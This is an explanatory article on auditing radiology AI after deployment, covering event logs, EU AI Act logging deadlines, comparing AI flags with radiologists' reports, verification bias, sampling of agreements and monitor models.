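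Radiologists have their own reason to object, because the log also records how long each of them spent on every scan and how often they overruled the software. A manager could use it to rank them. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in the bodies that govern the log. A hospital can also replace names with codes and let someone outside the department's management hold the key, since counting AI misreads doesn't require names. Codes offer little protection in a small department where everyone knows who worked which shift, so the hospital should also forbid using the log in performance reviews. British learning meetings already have a similar rule.

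A log also creates a privacy risk, because it is another place from which patients' data could leak. PACS-AI limits this risk by keeping images and results inside the hospital. An assessment under Québec's health privacy law found no structural barrier to using the platform, although a co-author of the PACS-AI paper led the assessment. It produced seven rules for each installation, including telling patients about the AI in the imaging consent form, setting dates for destroying data, and recording who looked at what, when and why.

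Storage is a smaller problem for radiology than the general estimates suggest. Noori and colleagues expect MedLog to need gigabytes or even terabytes a day at each hospital, partly because generative AI can run many times to complete one task. A triage tool usually runs once per scan, and its record can link to images the hospital already stores. If each record took 20 kilobytes, the hospital mentioned earlier with 145,063 chest X-rays a year would need about 3 gigabytes a year.

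Hospitals that use the AI more heavily could keep a short record of every run and a detailed record of a sample. The sample should be at least partly random. If a hospital keeps details only when something looks unusual, it will have few details from the cases that seem routine, where a missed bleed is most likely.

Scores can be harder to get from vendors, whose software may calculate a score but pass on only "flag" or "no flag". Vendors have some reason to withhold scores, because someone with enough of a model's inputs and outputs could build an imitation of it, as Noori and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital can install software to log the scans going in and the results coming out without the vendor's help, but it can't log a score that the vendor's software doesn't send. The best time to ask for scores is before signing the contract. A vendor that fears copying could round each score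 to the nearest tenth, which would still distinguish a finding the model almost flagged from one it missed completely. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still count misreads, but choosing a threshold will be much harder.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will require some logging, but the requirement does not apply yet. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and monitor the system after sale. The law lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a vendor of head CT software will have a lot of freedom to decide what to log.

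Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before they go on sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The logging requirements for these devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk systems listed separately for uses such as employment and education have to comply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission can also limit requirements that duplicate the medical device rules, so the details may change again.

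Software already on the market before these dates may be exempt for longer. Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, reports that the exemption lasts until the software's design changes significantly. Even without such a change, software used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030, so public hospitals will need to find out whether they count as public authorities for this purpose.

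Even logs that fully comply with the law may not be enough to investigate misreads. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions fall short of the law's aims when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how they share the work. This is an interpretation of the law, not a ruling, but the practical point is right for radiology. A log without the radiologist's actions can't show whether a misread was corrected or ended up in the report.

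The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Vendors must do the same for logs they control, so a hospital whose AI runs on the vendor's server should arrange access in its contract. Six months is long enough for the missed bleed in the example, which came to light after a week, but too short for lung screening in England, where the next scan that could reveal a missed tumour normally comes two years later.

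## Comparing AI results with clinicians' reports

A hospital can check its AI without waiting two years for an outcome, because the signed reports already give an expert's opinion on nearly every scan. Chow and colleagues found in interviews that many radiologists compare the AI's results with old reports because this is relatively simple. The comparison lists disagreements but doesn't show whether the AI or the radiologist was right, and some disagreements are about wording rather than the patient.

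### From two records to four groups

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well its triage software detected bleeding on 10,000 head CTs. Staff first match each AI result to the report on the same examination. They should match by examination number. A patient with a head injury may have several CTs in a week, so matching by name could pair Monday's result with Thursday's report.

They also need the report as the radiologist first signed it. If a colleague later added an addendum about a missed bleed, the current text will mention the bleed, so the software and the radiologist will appear to have agreed.

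Scans that the software failed to analyse should be counted separately. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, compared the results of a commercial bleed detector from Viz.ai with the reports on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. They did not record how many scans the detector had failed to process, so their results describe its performance only on the scans it did process.

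The next step is to turn each report into a yes or a no. A person can do this for a few hundred reports but hardly for 10,000. *Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment* (Maehara, 2025) describes an automated version for software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A data feed collects the AI's results and the CT reports, and a language model extracts the radiologist's finding from each report. A program then compares that finding with the AI's result, and staff can open individual cases on a dashboard.

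In this invented example, the 10,000 head CTs fall into four groups:

| | Bleed in the report | No bleed in the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a bleed | 430 | 480 |
| AI flags nothing | 40 | 9,050 |

If the hospital treats every report as correct, there were 470 bleeds and the software found 430 of them, a sensitivity of 91.5%. The 480 flags without a bleed in the report all count as false alarms, so the specificity is 95.0% (9,050 of 9,530).

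A single agreement figure would be much less useful. The software and the reports agree on 94.8% of these scans, but software that never flagged anything would agree on 95.3%, because that is the share of reports without a bleed. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) gives an overall figure of 97.8% for an Aidoc tool on 32,501 scans at Northwell Health. That figure is hard to judge without the separate ones, which were 98.2% for negative scans and 93.8% for positive scans.

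### Disagreements that come from the text

The simplest extraction programs search for keywords. The one in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* looked for terms such as "rib fracture" and "fx", and had rules for phrases such as "no evidence of". It labelled each report positive, negative or ambiguous, and the researchers checked a random sample of 200 reports by hand. Negation rules are essential because radiologists spend much of a report ruling things out, so a search for "haemorrhage" alone would pick up thousands of normal head CTs. But these rules can also miss a real finding if they treat the "no" in "No significant change in the subdural haemorrhage" as ruling out a bleed.

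Language models handle varied phrasing better but still make mistakes. Flanders and colleagues used nine of them to classify whether each report's impression, the radiologist's summary at the end, described an acute bleed inside the skull. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the impressions, including every case in which the models' consensus disagreed with the bleed detector. The smallest model did no better than chance. One of the best, Llama 3.3, flagged 85% of the reports that described a bleed, but 22% of the reports it flagged did not describe one. Most of these impressions came from disputed cases, so the model would probably do better on ordinary reports.

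Many of the models often classified a bruise on the scalp as a bleed inside the skull. The researchers' instructions specified "intracranial" but did not mention the scalp. If the detector correctly flagged nothing on such a scan, the comparison would wrongly count this as a missed bleed.

Other reports contain no clear answer. The two radiologists judged 236 of the 1,726 impressions (14%) to be ambiguous or incomplete. For example, "No change" means that there is a bleed if the previous scan showed one, so a model would need the earlier report to interpret it. Flanders and colleagues left these cases out. This is reasonable for testing the language models, but a hospital that did the same when testing its AI would probably discard some of the hardest scans.

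Another option is to count doubt as a yes. Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, using the X-rays of 1,772 emergency patients in France. Radiologists had been in doubt about only 15 patients, and expert review found abnormalities in 14 of them, so the rule suited the radiologists' reports. But the AI's result was doubtful for 11.7% of the cases. Counting those results as a no would have changed the AI's answer for about 200 patients, with no change to the software.

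The software and the radiologist may also use different definitions. Suppose the software flags an old collection of blood, and the radiologist writes "chronic subdural, no acute haemorrhage". If the vendor designed the software to find only fresh blood, the flag is a misread. If the software is meant to find blood of any age, the two agree, and the extraction program should have searched the report for any blood.

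Software that compares an AI's findings with the radiologist's report can flag a possible omission when the radiologist saw the abnormality but described it vaguely. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used such software in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. In a sample of 529 flagged reports, 17.8% contained phrases such as "known extensive disease" or "congestion". A radiologist who writes "known extensive disease" about a cancer patient has probably seen the nodules that the AI marked, but the software flags the report because the word "nodule" is missing.

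Even a rare extraction error can badly distort the result when most scans are normal. Suppose the program in the head CT example wrongly extracts a bleed from 1% of the reports that don't describe one. About 90 scans then move from the group of 9,050 to the group in which only the report is recorded as having a bleed, and about five of the 480 are wrongly counted as agreements. The software's apparent sensitivity falls from 91.5% to 77%, although it has missed no additional bleeds.

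A hospital should therefore test its extraction program before it trusts the comparison. In *Real World Performance Evaluation*, Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) refined their instructions to a language model on 400 head CT reports and tested them on another 100 labelled by senior radiologists before relying on the model for 52,719 reports. Keeping the 100 separate was good practice, but 100 is a small sample. If a program makes no mistakes on 100 normal reports, its true error rate on them could still be about 3%. A hospital would need about 300 normal reports without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

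The choice of language model also affects the score. Flanders and colleagues compared the same bleed detector, on the same scans, with different models' readings of the reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the detector scored 0.52 against GPT-4o alone and 0.57 against a vote of all nine models. They prefer the vote because it is more consistent, which is sensible, but the detector's higher score doesn't prove that the vote read the reports more accurately, which only a comparison with human readers can show.

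### Deciding who was right

After the hospital removes the disagreements caused by extraction errors, an expert needs to review the remaining scans. If the extraction made no mistakes in the example, all 520 disagreements are real. The expert finds 10 real bleeds among the 480 scans that only the AI flagged, and 35 among the 40 where only the report has a bleed. The AI therefore found 440 of 475 bleeds, or 92.6%.

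The sensitivity has hardly changed, but the hospital now knows of 505 AI misreads (470 false flags and 35 missed bleeds), all of which radiologists corrected. It can sort these by scanner, patient and type of bleed. It also knows of 15 wrong reports, ten of which missed a bleed that the software had flagged.

The calculation still assumes that all 430 bleeds in the first group are real and that all 9,050 scans in the last group are clear, so any shared misses remain undetected.

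The software and the radiologist may both correctly report a bleed but base this on different findings. The software might mark a harmless calcification on the left while the radiologist reports a real bleed on the right. The patient benefits from the flag, but the software would miss the bleed on a similar scan without the calcification. *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025) deals with this by comparing the lesions as well as the yes-or-no answers. It separates cases in which the AI and the report describe the same lesions from those in which they match only partly or the radiologist found additional lesions. A hospital could do the same for head CT if its event log includes the location that the software marked.

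Reports are wrong often enough to make adjudication worthwhile. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared routine reports on 495 head CTs with a separate reference standard. The reports missed 16 of 197 bleeds and described a bleed on 11 scans that had none. Perfect software judged against those reports would have appeared to miss 11 bleeds and raise 16 false alarms. The patients had just been treated for a stroke, so their scans were probably harder to read than most.

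The adjudicator's decision depends partly on what other information he or she sees. In the French X-ray study, a senior radiologist reviewed the cases in which the emergency doctor and the radiologist disagreed, using the patients' records but not the AI's results. The review changed about 9% of the radiologists' diagnoses in those cases. An adjudicator who knows which answer came from a colleague and which from the AI may favor the colleague's. Hiding both answers does little harm, provided the adjudicator still knows which question to settle.

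### Rescuing a patient and measuring the software

Hospitals can also use disagreements to find patients who need help now. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes how one health system did this for adult emergency CTs from March 2020 to September 2022. Aidoc software checked the scans for bleeding inside the skull, neck fractures and pulmonary embolism. A program emailed the quality team if the radiologist's report was negative, the software gave a high probability of a positive finding, and the radiologist had not opened the software's result. A second reader then checked the scan. If the radiologist had missed the diagnosis, staff corrected the report and documented that they had told the clinical team.

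The software prioritised 12,412 of 111,674 CTs as positive, and only 46 met all three conditions. The second readers confirmed a missed diagnosis in 26 of these. That is fewer than two reviews for every missed diagnosis, which is very efficient. In 85% of cases, staff completed the correction within 24 hours of the original report.

The 46 flags exclude every flag that the radiologist agreed with, so 26 of 46 (57%) is not the share of the software's flags that are correct. The 26 also don't give the radiologists' miss rate, because they leave out cases in which a radiologist opened the result, wrongly dismissed it and signed a negative report. The program sent no email in those cases.

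A rescue system also doesn't detect the software's own misses, because a patient whose bleed is already in the report doesn't need rescuing. In the example of 10,000 scans, a rescue team would review some or all of the 480 cases and could find the ten patients with unreported bleeds. It would never open the 40 scans where only the report describes a bleed, so the hospital would not learn about the 35 bleeds that its software missed.

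The chest X-ray system that Topff and colleagues tested had a similar gap. It flagged 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays (21.1%) for findings possibly missing from the report. A radiologist who worked for the vendor reviewed them all in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and selected 47. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed that 35 of these were important missed findings, mostly lung nodules. They rejected the other 12, seven because the finding wasn't clearly there and three because it was old and unchanged. The vendor's radiologist could not have known that a finding was old without the earlier images.

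Three seconds may be enough to recognise an obvious false alarm, and that speed made the search practical in this study. But the 5,242 rejected cases included AI misreads, true but unimportant findings, and findings that the radiologist had described in other words. The reviewer didn't record why each case was rejected, so nobody can calculate the AI's false-positive rate from them.

To measure the software's performance, a hospital has to review both kinds of disagreement, or a random sample of each, and record why each case was rejected or confirmed. Speed matters much less here, since a misread from last month counts as much as one from today. The same data feed can serve both purposes. Staff could check the most urgent cases the same day, and adjudicators could review the rest later. The rescue team should save its verdicts with the original report.

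### Why disagreement rates vary so much

The highest discrepancy rate comes from a study of lung nodules. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) examined 650 consecutive chest CTs at a Boston hospital that used an FDA-cleared tool to detect, locate and measure nodules. Eighteen specialist chest radiologists had written the reports with the AI's results available to them. The AI's results and the report agreed completely in 104 cases and had at least one discrepancy in the other 546 (84%). An experienced chest radiologist adjudicated those 546 cases and agreed with the original report in all but two.

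The 84% is less damaging to the software than it looks, because it includes any difference in the presence, number, size or location of nodules. If software and radiologists agreed on each of four such features 80% of the time, independently, they would agree on all four in only 41% of scans. In 206 of the 546 cases, the differences concerned only nodules or features that would not affect the patient's management. The researchers judged that the differences in the other 340 could matter. Of those, 180 were about detecting a nodule, and the rest were about its size, density or location in a particular lobe of the lung.

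Even the count of 340 may be too high. The study generally defines an important solid nodule as one of at least 6 mm, but its published examples of important misses include nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm. The adjudicator, one of the study's three authors, saw the AI's output and the original report. He may still be right, and software that misses an important nodule in anything like 180 of 650 scans would need urgent attention. But his near-total agreement with the reports is weaker evidence than the same agreement in a blind review would have been.

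Another study of lung nodules found a rate more than 300 times lower. *Clinical Implementation of a Combined Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (2023) describes a rescue system for emergency CTs that sent a case for review only if the AI found a nodule and the report mentioned none. The AI was trained on nodules between 6 and 30 mm. Of 19,246 CTs, the system sent 50 for review, and 34 reports received an addendum, after a median of 11 hours. Most of the missed nodules were on scans of the abdomen and pelvis, where the lungs appear only at the edge of the images. Twenty patients received new advice to have follow-up imaging.

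| Source | What counted as a disagreement | Share of examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues | Any difference in the presence, number, size or location of lung nodules | 84% |
| Topff and colleagues | One of several findings on a chest X-ray, marked by the AI and absent from the report | 21.1% |
| Iversen | A difference over whether there was a pulmonary embolism | 2.2% |
| *Clinical Implementation of a Combined Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* | A lung nodule found by the AI, with none in the report | 0.26% |
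| *Cross-Check QA* | A highly probable emergency finding, a negative report and an unopened AI result | 0.04% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the tools, because each rate depends on the rule for counting disagreements. A rule that covers many findings and both directions of disagreement will count more cases than one that covers a single finding in one direction. The rates also depend on radiologists' reporting habits. A radiologist may see five tiny nodules and mention only the largest, while software lists all five.

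Results also vary with the patients and the product. The software that Topff and colleagues tested disagreed with 20.1% of reports at a general hospital and 24.6% at a cancer centre, where more of the X-rays were abnormal. Three bleed detectors in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* raised false alarms on about 25%, 9% and 8% of the scans without a bleed. The detectors analysed different scans, so differences between patients may explain part of that gap.

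Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists tend to disagree with the AI less often when they can see its result. But agreement in their study was so low that they suspect many of the radiologists were not relying on the AI at all.

### An audit for pneumothorax

The Royal College of Radiologists avoids this effect by starting its example audit of chest X-rays in silent mode. Staff repeat the audit after the department switches the results on.

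The protocol has a simple version for departments without text-analysis software. Staff collect every X-ray that the AI flagged over a set period, then check the image and report to see whether each flag was right. This gives the share of correct flags but not sensitivity, because staff don't check the X-rays that the AI left unflagged. They also check whether the emergency doctor's notes mentioned the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) before the radiology report was available. This is useful because if the AI helps an emergency doctor spot a pneumothorax at midnight and the radiologist reports it in the morning, a comparison with the report would show only that the AI and the radiologist agreed.

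In the fuller version, a program searches the reports for pneumothorax, excludes phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares the rest with the AI's results. Staff then review the disagreements, ideally with an expert radiologist. The protocol defines a false positive as a flag that the report doesn't confirm, so if staff calculated the results before this review, every pneumothorax that the AI found and the original radiologist missed would count as a false positive.

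The college also proposes an "enhanced detection rate" to estimate how many missed cases the AI could have caught. Experts review the pneumothoraces that the AI flagged in silent mode but the original reports missed. Staff then divide the number confirmed by the total number of confirmed pneumothoraces in the audit. If eight of 200 confirmed cases were in this group, the rate would be 4%.

This figure is useful before switching the software on, but it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It assumes that radiologists will accept every correct flag, and it ignores cases they will miss because the AI flagged nothing. It also depends on the department as much as on the software, because the AI adds less when radiologists are careful. The 200 confirmed cases include only those that the AI or a radiologist found. If both had missed collapsed lungs in another 20 patients, the audit would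 have no record of them, and the true rate would be 3.6%.

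## Finding the errors that AI and clinician share

The comparison of 10,000 head CTs has the same gap. Nobody reread the 9,050 scans on which the software and the report were both negative, so there may have been more bleeds than the 475 counted. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects which patients get a more reliable test.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of how large verification bias can be. Doctors screen 500 people for cancer with an imaging test. Of the 100 people with abnormal results, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal results, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the people who have a biopsy, the test detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the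 people who don't have a biopsy have cancer at the same rates as those with the same test result who do, there are about 117 cancers in all and the test detects about 67 of them, a sensitivity of 57%.

A hospital that reviews only disagreements has less information than these doctors had. It checks none of the scans on which both results were negative, so it has no data for estimating how many of those scans both got wrong.

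### Reviewing a sample of the agreements

The hospital can find shared errors by also reviewing a random sample of the cases where the AI and the clinician agree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI systems that grade clinical text, because both sides of an agreement may have made the same error. The hospital can review a different share of each group of scans, as long as it knows the share. If experts read a random one in 18 of the scans in a group, each bleed they find counts as 18 when the hospital estimates the group's total.

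Suppose the hospital has already reviewed every disagreement. It then picks 100 scans at random from the 430 on which the software and the clinician both found a bleed, and 500 at random from the 9,050 on which neither did. Experts read them without seeing the software's result or the clinician's report. They confirm all 100 bleeds in the first group and find one bleed among the 500.

| Group | Scans | Reviewed | Bleeds found | Weight | Estimated bleeds |
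|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag, bleed in report | 430 | 100 | 100 | 4.3 | 430 |
| AI flag, no bleed in report | 480 | 480 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| No flag, bleed in report | 40 | 40 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| No flag, no bleed in report | 9,050 | 500 | 1 | 18.1 | 18 |

The weight is N/n, where N is the number of scans in the group and n is the number reviewed. With b for the bleeds found, the estimator is:

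Sensitivity = sum of (N/n × b) over the two flagged groups ÷ sum of (N/n × b) over all four groups

= (430 + 10) ÷ (430 + 10 + 35 + 18.1) = 440 ÷ 493.1 = 89.2%

Counting the 18 bleeds that both the software and the radiologists missed lowers the software's sensitivity from 92.6% to about 89% and the radiologists' from 97.9% to 94.3%. The software's specificity stays at about 95% because 18 scans make little difference among 9,500.

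The weights are valid only if the hospital chooses scans at random within each group. If staff pick scans that look interesting, they can't know each scan's chance of being sampled. Experts should read scans from all four groups in one mixed pile, because they would probably look less carefully if they knew that two readers had already called every scan normal. Even careful experts overlook some bleeds, which would make the estimate of 18 too low. A second expert would catch some of these but add to the cost.

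### How many scans to review

Finding one bleed in 500 scans gives only an imprecise estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1.1%. At the upper limit, the 9,050 scans would include about 100 shared misses, and sensitivity would be 77%.

Cronin and Vickers found that estimates of this kind are fragile. In their cancer example, the corrected sensitivity is 77% if the 40 biopsies after a normal test result find two cancers, and 87% if they find one. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test. Its estimate of the screening test's overall accuracy was about as imprecise as one from a study of 100 people who all had the reference test.

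The hospital can narrow the interval by reading more scans, and by choosing some of them according to risk:

| Scans reviewed, out of 9,050 | Bleeds found | Estimated shared misses (95% interval) | AI's sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 1 | 18 (1–100) | 89% (77–92%) |
| 2,000 at random | 4 | 18 (5–46) | 89% (84–92%) |
| All 1,050 higher-risk scans and a random 950 of the rest | 14 | 14 (14–45) | 90% (85–90%) |

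In the last row, the hospital first picks out 1,050 scans that are more likely to contain a missed bleed. These might have scored just below the software's threshold, or come from patients who soon had another head CT. Experts read all of them, plus a random 950 of the other 8,000. If 14 of the 18 missed bleeds are in the higher-risk group, the experts find those 14 and most likely none of the other four.

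With the same 2,000 readings, the hospital finds 14 missed bleeds instead of about four. It can correct more patients' reports and has more examples of what the software misses. The interval for sensitivity also narrows, almost entirely because its upper limit falls. The lower limit depends on how many ordinary scans the experts read, so a hospital that reviews only suspicious scans can't rule out a large number of shared misses among the rest.

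At three minutes a scan, 2,000 readings take 100 hours. That is a lot for one department, though hospitals that use the same version of the software could divide the work.

### Estimating shared misses from the overlap

Another method, capture-recapture, requires no extra reading. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. A hospital can treat the bleeds found by the software and those found by the radiologists as the two catches. The software found 440 real bleeds, the radiologists found 465, and both found 430 of the same ones. The estimated total is 440 × 465 ÷ 430, or about 476, one more than the experts had confirmed.

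This estimate is far too low if the blind review is roughly right. Capture-recapture assumes that radiologists are equally likely to catch a bleed whether or not the software caught it. In the example, they missed 10 of the 440 bleeds that the software flagged (2%), but about 18 of the 53 that it didn't flag (34%). Difficult bleeds and automation bias both make radiologists more likely to miss the bleeds that the software missed, so the formula underestimates the total and makes the software look better than it is. In 500 scans, the experts found one bleed that both had missed, which is already more than the 0.8 that the formula predicts for all 9,050.

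Adding up misses from several sources can also leave some out. In an article for Radiology Business, the chief medical officer of vRad, a company whose radiologists read six million examinations a year, calculated how often they miss certain findings. The calculation counted misses that came to light through the company's AI, second readings and malpractice claims. The miss rate was 1% for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and 49% for fluid collections around the spinal cord. The true rates could be higher, because the count may not include findings that escaped all these checks.

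### What later tests can reveal

Some patients later have a test or an illness that shows the AI and the clinician both missed something. If the hospital links these later findings to its event log, it can find such misses without rereading thousands of normal scans. But patients with later evidence are not a random sample.

Pathology is the best evidence of cancer, but doctors normally take tissue only when they suspect cancer. In a prostate screening study that Cronin and Vickers re-examined, 705 of 6,691 men had a biopsy. For men under 60, the published figures implied that the blood test had missed no cancers below a certain low cutoff. By a rough calculation, one cancer below that cutoff would have reduced the test's estimated sensitivity at that cutoff from 100% to 80%.

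Statistical methods can correct for doctors' choices if the records contain whatever influenced those choices. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a correction that uses imaging and clinical information as well as the test result, but this correction can't account for a surgeon's unrecorded hunch.

A repeat scan can reveal a missed bleed within days, but mostly in patients who got worse or were already under observation. The bleed may also be new, so an expert has to look at the first scan again. An expert who knows where the bleed turned up will see a faint one more easily, and may blame the original reader for missing something barely visible. It is fairer to mix the first scan with others and not tell the expert which patient came back.

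Hospitals already record readmissions, so checking them covers more patients. But patients return for many reasons, so a readmission is a reason to review the first scan rather than proof of a miss. Some misses will also go undetected, because a patient with a small missed bleed may recover at home, go to another hospital, or die without another scan.

Cancer screening programmes can count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Some of these tumours were invisible or absent at screening, so radiologists have to reread the earlier images. The count omits slow-growing cancers that cause no symptoms before the next round. By the time the programme has a full count, the vendor may have replaced the AI software.

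Each of these sources gives a minimum number of shared misses and helps the hospital choose scans for its higher-risk group, but none can replace the random sample from the other scans.

### Readings without the AI

The blind review estimates how many bleeds the software and the radiologist both missed, but not how many of those misses the software caused. To estimate that, the hospital needs to know how often radiologists miss bleeds on similar scans when they read without the software.

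One source of evidence is the readings that radiologists record before they see the AI's result. But radiologists may be more careful than usual when they know they are recording a first opinion, and these readings do not reveal a bleed that they miss both before and after seeing the AI's result.

In silent mode, before launch, radiologists read every scan without seeing the software's output, so any misses they share with it can't be due to automation bias. If experts review a random sample of agreements from this period and another from after launch, a rise in shared misses suggests that radiologists have begun to rely on the software. Changes in the patients, the staff or the software version could also explain the rise.

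Withholding the result at random avoids this problem, because the hospital compares scans from the same weeks. A computer might hide the software's result on one scan in ten, and experts would review samples from both groups. But shared misses are rare. In the worked example, the software missed about 53 bleeds in 10,000 scans, so only about five would fall in the withheld group. Fifty hospitals of that size would together have about 265 in their withheld groups, enough to reveal a large effect.

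Withholding the software's results would deny some patients the benefit of a useful tool. In the earlier example of 1,000 bleeds, radiologists missed 50 without the software and 42 with it, so withholding the results for a tenth of those patients would lead to about one extra missed bleed. The hospital can avoid most of this harm by showing the result as soon as the radiologist has signed the report. A radiologist who then sees a flag can look again and correct the report within minutes. Some radiologists might be less careful with their first reading if they know the result is coming, but the same is true of any second check.

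Triage software is harder to test this way. Hiding its result could keep a patient with a bleed from moving up the queue, and the delay may do harm. The hospital should therefore hide results only when the queue is short, or leave triage out of the experiment. Large studies of breast screening have found more cancers with AI, so permanently withholding its results there would be difficult to justify. If a tool has no proven benefit, patients whose results are withheld may be no worse off, and possibly better off. An ethics committee should approve any such experiment and set a point at which it stops.

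### A second AI as monitor

A second AI can check far more scans than experts can. Ridley's *AI speeds up peer review by flagging potential missed reads* describes a study led by Sarah Thomas of Duke University that used software to search a month of chest CTs for suspicious liver lesions missing from the reports. The software flagged 136 scans, and radiologists confirmed a missed lesion on 13 of them. Reviewing about ten scans to find each missed lesion is efficient, but Ridley describes radiologists reviewing only the flagged scans, so the 13 exclude any lesions that both the software and the original radiologists missed.

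Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for commercial AI that detects bleeding on head CTs. They trained five neural networks to do the same task, using a public collection of 18,370 examinations. Each network decides whether a scan shows a bleed, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial product, so it needs no access to the product's inner workings. They tested the monitor alongside an FDA-cleared detector on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which had a bleed.

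The detector flagged nothing on 2,076 scans, which divide as follows:

| Detector flagged no bleed | No bleed present | Bleed present |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 847 | 117 |
| At least one network disagreed | 697 | 415 |

The paper labels these counts only as positive or negative. They match the total of 1,315 bleeds only if the labels refer to the detector's results rather than to the patients, so the detector missed 532 bleeds, or 40%, which is a very high share. The rates in the table may not apply elsewhere, because the test scans may have been unusually difficult and 45% of them showed a bleed, compared with about 17% in a recent check of Stanford's routine scans.

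At least one network disagreed with the detector on 415 of the 532 missed bleeds, which makes the monitor useful for choosing scans for a higher-risk group. But all six models agreed that 964 scans were clear, and 117 of those (12%) had a bleed. Fang and colleagues found that the errors shared by all the models mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. The researchers don't know whether the vendor used the public collection, so the networks and the detector may have learned from the same scans.

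The monitor was also less useful as a live warning for missed bleeds when bleeds were rare. Fang and colleagues calculated what would happen if radiologists rechecked unflagged scans on which all five networks disagreed with the detector, assuming that the radiologists corrected every error they checked. With bleeds on 5% of scans, accuracy improved by 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If both percentages refer to the same scans, radiologists would make three or four unnecessary checks for each error they corrected. They might resent this during a busy shift, but for an audit it is far more efficient than reading 500 random scans to find one bleed.

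The researchers acknowledge that a unanimous vote could also give radiologists false confidence. The hospital still has to include some scans with unanimous votes in its random sample.

### Language models as judges

Hospitals may use a language model as a judge to grade AI-drafted text against written criteria. When the AI and the clinician both miss a finding, the report omits it, and judges are poor at noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a comparison of eight judge designs, which were good at detecting added or changed facts but little better than chance at telling an intact clinical note from the same note with one fact removed. In another evaluation, judges limited to answering pass or fail passed 89–100% of the answers on children's care that physicians had rated unsafe.

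Judges detected more omissions when they checked each fact in the transcript of a visit against the note. In radiology, the scan is the equivalent of the transcript, so if neither the draft nor the signed report mentions a bleed, a judge that reads only text can't detect the omission. A judge that also reads images is another monitor model and may miss the same bleeds as the software that wrote the draft. Adding judges from other companies doesn't fully solve this, because different models can share errors. In the evaluation of children's care, judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

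### When no radiologist writes a report

With autonomous reporting, software reports the X-rays it considers normal, and radiologists read only the rest. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, has European certification for software that does this with chest X-rays. In Britain, the law still requires a human operator to sign off each report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). The paper also points out that departments lose their discrepancy audits when they switch to autonomous reporting, because there is no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's result. If the software misses an abnormality and clears the X-ray, the patient's doctor receives a normal report that no radiologist has checked.

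The evidence from before deployment is encouraging but weak. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% for abnormal X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low, yet concluded that the software was ready for clinical practice. The only large study in real conditions was their own, in which software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones. It raised no false alarms on 315,201 normal X-rays, which would be surprising if radiologists had judged those X-rays independently of the software.

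Comparing AI results with old reports can't count the findings that both missed, however many reports are used. A British study used 82,761 reports to test Oxipit's software, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Reports are also an unreliable guide to what is normal. In a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays, summarised by Oxipit, the original reports called 4,451 normal, but a consensus reading put the number at 4,644.

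A Danish study avoided this weakness by comparing both the software and the reports with a separate standard. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* says that 1,100 of the study's 1,529 patients had abnormal X-rays. Oxipit's software caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and the routine reports caught 72.3%, according to Vasilev and colleagues. That is a strong argument for the software, but it cleared only 130 X-rays, and ten of those, or one in 13, were abnormal. The share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal would be much lower in a healthier population.

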